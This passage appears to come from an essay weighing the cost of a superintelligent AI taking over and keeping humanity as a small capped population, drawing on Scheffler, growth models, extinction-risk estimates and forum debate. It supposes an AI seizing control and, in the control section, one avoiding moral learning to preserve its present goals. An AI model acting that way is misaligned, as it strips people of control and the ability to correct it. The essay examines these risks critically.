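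In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value depends on other humans living on after them, which he calls the "afterlife". He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects many projects would then seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer that might take a century to find, and that even reading, music and good food might offer less.

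Scheffler's other example comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies any sooner than they would have anyway, yet he thinks most people would be filled with grief and apathy. By contrast, people already know that everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, and they carry on with their lives. He concludes that in some ways it matters more to us that strangers will be born in the future than that we and the people we love will go on living.

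On this argument, the loss falls on people who know that nobody will follow them. Even someone with a person-affecting view can accept this, because it doesn't depend on people who are never born having any claim to exist.

In comments published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt replied that friendship, music and many other things are worth having for their own sake, whatever happens later. Susan Wolf asked why imminent extinction should drain life of its value when distant extinction, which is almost certain, doesn't. She also thought the last people might find a new reason to live in caring for one another. Scheffler's predictions about how people would feel are plausible, but they come from thought experiments, and no one has lived through either situation.

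A last generation kept by an AI would be in the same position as the people in the novel, although better cared for. If the AI also stopped them from ageing, they would not need successors to finish their long projects. Scheffler would probably not find this reassuring, because he also argues in the book that people can value their lives as they do only because those lives end.

A small permanent population would meet his condition in one sense, since there would always be people to come later. They need not be anyone's own descendants, so it wouldn't matter to his argument that only about one person in 800,000 could be replaced under a cap of 10,000. It is less certain that they could continue what earlier people cared about. Someone who writes poems in Welsh wants future readers of Welsh, and a population that small would speak few languages. An AI could read the poems, but many poets would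 not consider that the same.

The AI's abilities might undermine some projects even without a cap. If it could cure cancer in an afternoon, human cancer research would lose its purpose however many people came later.

### Discovery

For most of history, knowledge grew because each generation learned from its ancestors and added a little. Ord points out that without this, even a crude iron shovel would have remained beyond human reach. Economists who study growth have turned the relationship between people and ideas into a simple model, in which A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant:

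dA/dt = δ × L × A^(1−β)

If β is above zero, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated β at about 3 for the United States economy. They also found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

With a constant number of researchers and a starting growth rate of g a year, the stock of ideas after t years is (1 + βgt)^(1/β) times its original size. If g is 1% and β is 3, productivity is 1.6 times higher after a century, 3.1 times higher after 1,000 years and about 310 times higher after a billion years. If growth stayed at 1%, productivity would reach that level within 600 years. A population of 10,000 with the same share of researchers would start with growth 800,000 times slower, and its productivity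 would be 3.4 times higher after a billion years.

The model implies that a fixed population never stops learning but learns more and more slowly. Jones (2022) found in *The End of Economic Growth?* that progress stops if the population keeps shrinking, because the stock of ideas approaches a limit.

These calculations assume that people do the research. A superintelligence could make discoveries without them, so the living standards of the humans it kept would depend on what it chose to share. Slower human discovery would then matter mainly to people who valued making discoveries themselves, and to anyone who had to manage without the AI.

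### Culture, accidents and control

A fixed population's culture wouldn't necessarily change more slowly. If people lived for 80 years, newcomers would arrive at roughly today's rate, but if they lived for 1,000 years, the rate would be less than a tenth of that. Some changes happen because the old give way to the young. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had not worked with that scientist published markedly more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A society whose leading figures stayed for centuries might miss much of this kind of new work. But people could also change their minds more readily if they had hundreds of years to do it, and some would welcome a more stable culture.

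The 125 billion lives in the table also require a population of 10,000 to survive for a billion years. For an even chance of that, the yearly risk of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. At a yearly risk of one in a million, a population of 10,000 would have, on average, only about 125 million lives before it died out, a thousandth of the number in the table.

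A superintelligent keeper could protect humans from asteroids and disease far better than they could protect themselves. But everyone would then depend on one protector, which might break down, lose a war with another AI or change its mind. People living independently around many stars would not all be exposed to the same failure. A population cap would not necessarily stop people from spreading out. Eight billion people could live in thousands of places, but 10,000 would have to split into very small groups to do the same.

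Population size would also affect whether people could recover if the keeper disappeared. Eight billion people with farms, factories and universities could probably run their own affairs again. Ten thousand might have lost too many skills to do the same, and would need many generations to rebuild them.

The takeover itself would deprive people of control, and removing the cap would not restore it while the AI remained in power. Ord says humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error, because it gets no second attempt. People under a cap also couldn't count on the AI to learn better values. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an immortal human dictator who avoids finding out what is morally valuable, to keep their preferences from changing. An AI that wanted to keep its present goals might do the same.

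### Survival or the stars?

Most people may not care much about losing a future among the stars. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argued that people care much more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the universe's resources. The commenter therefore thought it mattered whether warnings that AI would kill everyone were true. If humanity was more likely to survive with a tiny share of the universe, a false claim would have frightened people who cared little about the rest.

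Soares replied that he was mostly concerned with making the future of the physical universe wonderful. He agreed that many people say they want only pleasant lives for themselves and their families, but guessed they would realise on reflection that they were mistaken. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky call confining humanity to a terrarium "a waste of a universe". Christiano, who thought survival more likely than Soares did, also said he cared a lot about humanity building an excellent and flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people literally died.

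The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* separates extinction risks from "stagnation risks", in which people survive but lose their potential. According to the post, most ethical views would probably treat preventing extinction as a priority. A permanent population cap would be a form of stagnation, so there is likely to be less agreement that preventing one is a priority.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about 23% thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The share rose to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about 77% when the researchers told people that humanity, if it survived,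 would have a very long and much better future.

These answers partly support both the commenter and Soares. Most people don't think first of future generations when they imagine mass death, but many more do when no one dies or when they are told what those generations could have. The survey was about extinction, though, so it can't show how many people would object to a cap that let a small population live on.

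People who care about human survival rather than settling space may still object to a cap, depending on its size. Someone who cares only about their family and society would have little reason to mind a cap that the population never reached, but could object strongly to a cap of 10,000 people, which would end most families and societies.
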